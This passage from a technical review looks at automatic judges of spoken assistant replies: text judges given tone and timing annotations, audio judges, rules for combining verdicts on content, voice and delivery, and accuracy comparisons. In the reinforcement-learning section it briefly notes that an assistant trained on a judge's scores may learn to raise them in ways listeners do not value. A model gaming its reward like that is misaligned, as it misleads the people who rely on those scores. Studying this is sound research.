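The best version reached 0.776, above the audio judge's 0.618. When the text judge relied on the classifiers' labels for the user, it still reached 0.723. Yang and colleagues found that the audio judge's reasoning often inferred a plausible situation from the words and ignored the tone or made it up.

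But the first row shows that the text judge had most of its advantage without any information about how the assistant sounded. Given true labels for the user, it reached a correlation of 0.757. Adding a description of the assistant's tone raised the correlation by only 0.019, and adding an emotion tag instead lowered it by 0.026. Yang and colleagues suggest that emotion tags suit assistants poorly, because an assistant's tone is more often apologetic, reassuring or professional than angry or afraid.

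The choice of replies partly explains why tone added so little. Many of them had the wrong words for the user's mood, which a text judge can detect as soon as it knows that mood. Four synthesizers, however, read the same suitable text, so their replies differed only in sound:

| Synthesizer | Experts' average score | Text judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini-tts | 4.47 | 4.65 |
| Sesame | 4.26 | 4.58 |
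| CosyVoice | 4.02 | 4.52 |
| YourTTS | 3.97 | 4.46 |

The text judge ranked the four in the same order as the experts, so the tone descriptions contained useful information. But the experts scored the best 0.50 points above the worst, while the judge scored it only 0.19 points higher. On a five-point scale, an average gap of 0.19 could mean that the judge gave both replies the same score in about four pairs out of five. This judge may be good enough to choose a synthesizer, but it would probably often give a warm reply and a brisk one the same score.

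Two features of the test also favour the text judge. The experts who scored the replies had written the guideline in the judge's prompt. For the synthetic requests about emotion, the team kept only recordings that emotion2vec scored highly for the intended emotion. The judge's emotion classifier is a further-trained version of emotion2vec, so it probably makes fewer mistakes on these recordings than it would on ordinary speech.

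### From annotations to a training reward

Yang and colleagues also used the judge to train a voice assistant. Running every tool on every reply was too slow for reinforcement learning, so they first used the annotation tools and text judge to score 320,000 replies, 32 for each of 10,000 requests. They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni as an audio judge to predict those scores from the recordings alone.

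The assistant was Kimi-Audio. It first learned from example replies that suited the user's voice, then from the new judge's scores. The pipeline rated the results on the full benchmark, while ten people who knew little about the project, and had not seen the scoring guideline, rated a smaller sample:

| Version of Kimi-Audio | Pipeline's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.35 | 2.70 |
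| After training on example replies | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 4.38 | 4.30 |

People also rated the replies higher after reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the labels were useful. Their ratings rose by 0.31 points, while the pipeline's scores rose by 0.43. Part of that difference may come from the smaller sample, but an assistant trained on a judge's scores may also learn to raise them in ways listeners don't care about.

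The comparison doesn't separate better wording from better delivery. Much of the improvement may have come from choosing words that suited the user's mood, since the reply's tone had little influence on the pipeline's scores. Such training could teach the assistant to offer the distressed user sympathy without teaching it to sound sympathetic.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that ordinary listeners were more forgiving than the experts and often gave high scores when a tone was only slightly wrong. A developer who wants labels that reflect most users' preferences may therefore not need to penalize every small mismatch.

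### Word timings and the judging of pace

Timing is easier to turn into text than tone is. *Game-Time* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether voice assistants can follow instructions about when and how fast to speak. The tasks include counting to ten within ten seconds, staying silent before answering, keeping a steady beat and saying "scissors" at the right moment in rock-paper-scissors.

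Whisper-medium transcribes the user and the assistant separately, with a timestamp for every word, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the assistant followed the instruction. Suppose the assistant has a ten-second limit for counting. It says "Okay, I'll start now", begins counting at 3.0 seconds and finishes at 12.2 seconds. The count took 9.2 seconds, so the assistant met the limit, but a program that measured from the first word might fail it. Chang and colleagues prefer a language model to fixed rules because it can identify which words belong to the task.

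They compared the text judge with people and with an audio judge that also used Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Judge | Spearman correlation with people | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with word timings | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Audio | 0.643 | 0.625 |

The correlations are based on 140 scores, so for a value of 0.675 the true correlation could be between about 0.57 and 0.76. The text judge's lead may therefore be due to chance. But the text judge was cheaper, so a developer would have little reason to use the audio judge for these tasks.

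Human error may explain some of the disagreement between the text judge and people. Without a clock, few listeners can tell whether a silence lasted eight seconds or ten, but the text judge can calculate its length from timestamps. Chang and colleagues suggest that the judge may be more objective than people for such tasks. For preference labels, though, listeners' impressions may matter more than the exact length, because a pause that feels awkward is a problem even if it is shorter than the user requested.

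The choice of text model also matters. Chang and colleagues picked Gemini 2.5 Pro after it handled timed transcripts better than other models in a preliminary study. A developer who doubts a model's arithmetic can use an ordinary program to measure each pause, much as the Moshi team did to find long silences, and give the judge the results.

### Errors that pass from the tools to the judge

A text judge has no recording to check the annotations against, so it has to accept whatever the tools report. If an emotion classifier tags 80% of replies correctly and its errors are independent, both tags in a pair will be correct 64% of the time. The judge will still label some of the remaining pairs correctly, but it will mislabel others and give a sensible explanation for the wrong label.

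Errors that favour one voice are worse because collecting more pairs would not correct them. If the classifier tends to label a deep voice "sad" and a high voice "happy", the judge may consistently prefer the deep-voiced assistant's replies when users share bad news. A speech recognizer that struggles with one assistant's accent causes the same problem.

Words can also influence a classifier meant to assess only the voice. PolyTone training raised the judge's correlation with experts by 0.039 for emotion and 0.034 for sarcasm, which suggests that the classifiers had partly relied on words. In the running example, both replies begin with "I'm so sorry". A classifier that reacts to those words could label both "sad", and the judge would then call a tie or prefer the brisk reply for some unrelated reason.

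TRACE also has no field for some sounds, such as a whistle or a mispronounced word. Chandra and colleagues designed the record by hand and acknowledge that it may omit finer details. They tested it only in English, and people express sympathy or excitement differently across languages and cultures.

Annotations make it much easier to check whether the judge's choice depends on the measurements of how a reply was spoken. A developer can swap the measurements between the warm and brisk replies, leave the words in place, and run the judge again. If the judge chose the warm reply because of its annotations, its choice should switch. Changing one field at a time, such as speed or emotion, would then show which measurement affected the choice.

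## Combining verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery

Even if a judge measures delivery well, its overall verdict depends on how much delivery counts. One reply may have better content and the other a better voice, but a preference label records only one verdict. A developer therefore needs a rule for combining the verdicts on content, voice quality and delivery.

Asking the judge for a single overall verdict doesn't avoid the problem, because the judge then applies unstated weights. Huo and colleagues compared five audio judges with listeners on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one worded more fully than the other. With a tie counted as half a win, the judges preferred the fuller version 70.7% of the time and listeners 54.7%. When the same speaker read the same sentence in two ways, the judges preferred happy delivery to neutral 53.1% of the time and listeners 40.7%. The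 listeners' figures come from only 18 and 15 pairs, but the results suggest that the judges favored full wording and cheerful delivery more than people did.

A scoring scale can also combine verdicts by a rule it doesn't state. In *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026), the description of a score covers content, fluency and delivery together and marks delivery as the core criterion. If a reply has perfect content but stiff delivery, the judge has to decide how much the delivery should lower the score.

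### One pair, three labels

Suppose two assistants answer the user whose father is in hospital. Reply A offers to cancel tomorrow's meetings, as she asked, but it sounds brisk and its audio crackles slightly. Reply B sounds clear and warm but offers to cancel next week's meetings. A is better on content, and B is better on voice quality and delivery.

| Rule | How it works | Label for this pair |
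|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The verdict given on at least two of the three dimensions becomes the label | B is better |
| Content first | The winner on content wins. If content is tied, delivery decides, and then voice quality | A is better |
| Cap | A reply is acceptable only if its content and delivery are both acceptable | Both bad |

An assistant trained on the first label would learn that a kind voice can make up for cancelling the wrong meetings. One trained on the second would learn to get the day right even if it sounds brisk. The third label indicates that both replies need work, but it provides no preference to train on.

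Weighting the verdicts differently can also produce the first two results. Each verdict scores +1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie. With equal weights, the total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so B wins. With weights of 4 for content, 2 for delivery and 1 for voice quality, the total is 4 − 2 − 1 = +1, so A wins. These weights give the same winner as the content-first rule on every pair, because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. No set of weights can reproduce the cap, because under it no advantage in content makes up for unacceptable delivery.

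The rules also give different results when the warm and brisk replies have the same words and equally clear audio. The verdict is then "both good" on content and on voice quality, and the warm reply wins on delivery. A majority vote gives "both good", which leaves out the only difference between the replies. The other two rules pick the warm reply.

### Three judges and a vote

Manakul and colleagues tested majority voting on SpeakBench with three judges, all the same audio model with different prompts. The first prompt covered only the words, as if the judge were reading a transcript. The second covered tone, rhythm and expressiveness, and the third covered clarity, naturalness and fluency. Each judge named a winner or a tie, and the majority decided.

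The table shows the Spearman correlation between the judges' ranking of thirteen assistants and listeners' ranking.

| Method | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.731 | 0.846 |
| Three judges | 0.802 | 0.912 |
| Three judges with four labelled examples | 0.846 | 0.857 |

Voting improved both rankings, but the gains are small for a test of this size. With thirteen assistants, moving one of them four or five places into its correct position would have about the same effect. Adding examples raised one model's correlation and lowered the other's by similar amounts, so some of these changes may be noise. The single judge's prompt also left out voice quality, so the gain from voting may have come from adding that criterion, or from asking three times, rather than from keeping the criteria separate.

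The Gemini ensemble made its largest error on a cascade of a speech recognizer, Llama 3 and a synthesizer, which it ranked third and listeners ranked seventh. Majority voting may have caused the error, because an assistant like this can win two of the three votes with good wording and a clear voice even if it ignores a request to whisper. The published rankings don't include the separate votes that would confirm this.

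For labels on single pairs, Manakul and colleagues themselves conclude that their best prompting methods are still insufficient for judging every aspect of delivery.

### TRACE's overall accuracy

Chandra and colleagues tested combining rules on single pairs. In their system, TRACE, the text judge returns three verdicts, and a fixed rule combines them into an overall one. The rule is content first for SpeakBench and the cap for S2S-Arena, where more of the requests depend on emotion.

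They also ran every judge with a majority vote instead. All the judges used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the table shows their accuracy on the team's new labels.

| Judge | SpeakBench: vote | SpeakBench: content first | S2S-Arena: vote | S2S-Arena: cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | 61.2% | 62.7% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Audio judge | 58.0% | 61.1% | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| TRACE | 66.5% | 68.6% | 40.4% | 57.0% |

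TRACE had the highest accuracy under every rule. On SpeakBench, adding measurements of the sound improved accuracy more than changing the rule did. TRACE scored 5.3 points higher than the transcript judge when both used a vote, while switching to content first added only 2.1 points. TRACE's 68.6% is also far above the roughly 37% a judge could get by always giving the same label.

The rule mattered more on S2S-Arena, where replacing the vote with the cap raised TRACE's accuracy by 16.6 points. It also raised the transcript judge's accuracy by 11.5 points, although that judge had no new information about the replies.

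In one of the team's S2S-Arena examples, TRACE rated the first reply better on content and voice quality but marked delivery "both bad". A majority vote or the content-first rule would have made the first reply the winner. The cap changed the result to "both bad", which matched the annotator's verdict.

### Fewer false winners, fewer true ones

Most of TRACE's lead on S2S-Arena comes from rejecting bad pairs more often. The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of pairs and adds a judge that always answers "both bad".

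| Judge | Named a winner when both replies were bad (181 pairs) | Found the true winner (113 pairs) | Correct overall (314 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge | 133 (73.5%) | 95 (84.1%) | 144 (45.9%) |
| Audio judge | 128 (70.7%) | 98 (86.7%) | 149 (47.5%) |
| TRACE | 88 (48.6%) | 83 (73.5%) | 179 (57.0%) |
| Always "both bad" | 0 | 0 | 181 (57.6%) |

TRACE named a false winner in 40 fewer pairs than the audio judge but missed 15 more true winners. This tradeoff raised its accuracy because bad pairs are common in this dataset, but the same tradeoff could lower accuracy in a dataset where most replies are acceptable.

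The judge that always answers "both bad" scored slightly higher than TRACE, but it would be useless for preference labels because it never picks a reply. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for developers who train on pairs with a winner. They need to know what share of the named winners are right. That share is at most 49% for TRACE (83 of 171), 43% for the audio judge and 42% for the transcript judge. The true shares are lower if the judges also picked the wrong winner or named one when both replies were good.

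These percentages count every choice between two bad replies as an error. The original S2S-Arena labels suggest that such choices often reflect a real preference, so a developer who only needs to know which reply is better might prefer the audio judge's labels. TRACE's extra caution is more useful for deciding whether a reply is good enough to use as an example.

### A rule chosen for each dataset

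Chandra and colleagues chose a different rule for each dataset to match its purpose. They justify the cap by citing how often both replies in S2S-Arena have bad delivery, but they counted this using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Choosing the rule on half the pairs and scoring it on the other half would be a stricter test.

The human verdicts show that the rules would transfer badly. On SpeakBench, the cap would label every pair with bad delivery on both sides "both bad", and at least 298 of those labels would be wrong. Even with the annotator's verdicts as input, the cap could score no more than 40%. On S2S-Arena, the content-first rule could score no more than 68%, because it would label at most 80 pairs "both bad", while the annotator gave 181 pairs that label.

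The two rules may also partly reflect the two annotators' different standards, so a developer with new requests can't tell from these results which rule would suit them.

The cap also makes the overall label depend heavily on one tool. Removing the emotion scores from TRACE's records lowered its overall accuracy on S2S-Arena from 57.0% to 42.4%, below the transcript judge's. On SpeakBench, where delivery only breaks ties, accuracy stayed about the same, at 70.0%.

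The team's formula for applying the cap also wrongly treats the loser of any verdict as unacceptable, although the annotation rules allow a winner between two acceptable replies. If both replies are acceptable, but A is slightly more helpful and B slightly warmer, the formula returns "both bad". To avoid this, a developer could ask separately whether each reply is acceptable and which one is better.

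### Splitting the work between judges

With separate verdicts, a developer can use a different judge for each dimension. A text model can judge content from the transcript, which avoids the loss of accuracy that GPT-4o showed on recordings. An audio judge or a set of measuring tools can assess delivery. Yang and colleagues divided the work similarly. They had an audio model describe each reply's tone and told it to ignore the words.

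Arora and colleagues avoided combining verdicts by building separate training pairs for each dimension. For voice quality, they made 32,000 pairs in which both recordings had the same words, and used an automatic quality score to choose between them. In another 21,600 same-word pairs, they favored the recording whose emotion was closer to that of the person in the original telephone call.

Each training set improved what it targeted when used alone. The team measured emotional match by ranking five systems on each reply, with 1 as the best. Training on the emotion pairs alone improved the assistant's average rank from 2.29 to 1.98, but training on all the sets together worsened it to 3.00. Arora and colleagues suggest that the content labels encouraged safe, generic replies with less emotion.

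The trade-off remained after training on separate sets, and the balance depended partly on how many pairs each set contained. Emotion pairs made up only 13% of the total. The team acknowledges that its method doesn't model conflicts between goals.

The alternative is to state the weights explicitly. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a speech synthesizer, adds scores for correct words, similarity to the target voice and sound quality, each with a weight of 1. Using the combined score improved all three. But equal weights give equal influence only if the scores vary by similar amounts. If two recordings typically differ by a whole point in quality but only 0.1 in similarity, quality will nearly always determine which one gets the higher total.

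*TTS-1* also applies its style and emotion rewards only when the script contains a tag such as whispering or anger. A preference pipeline could likewise give delivery more weight when a user is upset or asks for a particular voice, and less when the user asks for a phone number. Users don't tag their requests, though, so another model would have to recognize these cases.

Developers can also learn the weights from people. Lu and colleagues trained their reward model to apply different criteria, to replace "brittle, handcrafted rules". A simpler method is to have listeners give separate verdicts and an overall verdict on the same pairs, then fit a model that predicts the overall verdict from the separate ones, as Chandra and colleagues did with their annotators' labels.

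Fitting the weights to an automatic judge's verdicts would be riskier. If the judge assessed delivery badly, the fitted model would give the delivery verdicts little or no weight, even if listeners cared a great deal about delivery. High agreement with the judge would then hide how little information its labels contained about tone.

A voice quality score can be a poor substitute for asking listeners which voice they prefer, even when the words are identical. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), listeners compared actors' recordings with synthetic versions of the same turns. They judged the synthetic voice more human in 19% of trials but preferred to talk to it in 36%. None of three automatic naturalness scores predicted which voices people wanted to talk to.

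### When words and tone depend on each other

Separate verdicts can fail completely when the right tone depends on the words, as it does with sarcasm and teasing. Suppose a user laughs as she tells her assistant that she has missed her train again. Two possible answers would come across quite differently in two tones:

| Words | Light tone | Serious tone |
|---|---|---|
| "Third time this week. Well done!" | A friendly joke | A hurtful remark |
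| "I'm sorry, that must be frustrating." | Sounds mocking | Kind |

A content judge that reads only the words gives a sentence the same rating in every tone, and a delivery judge that ignores the words gives a tone the same rating for every sentence. If the content judge rates the joke at least as highly as the apology, the joke will do at least as well as the apology in the serious tone, where the joke is hurtful. If it rates the apology higher, the apology will do at least as well as the joke in the light tone, where the apology sounds mocking. Changing the weights can't solve this, because the same problem arises with any rule in which a better verdict never counts against a reply.

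One judge therefore has to consider the words and the tone together. This could be an audio judge, or a text judge that reads the transcript with a description of the tone. A developer could keep the separate verdicts and add a fourth on whether the tone suits the words and the user's situation. To test that verdict directly, the developer could record all four combinations in the table and have listeners rate them.
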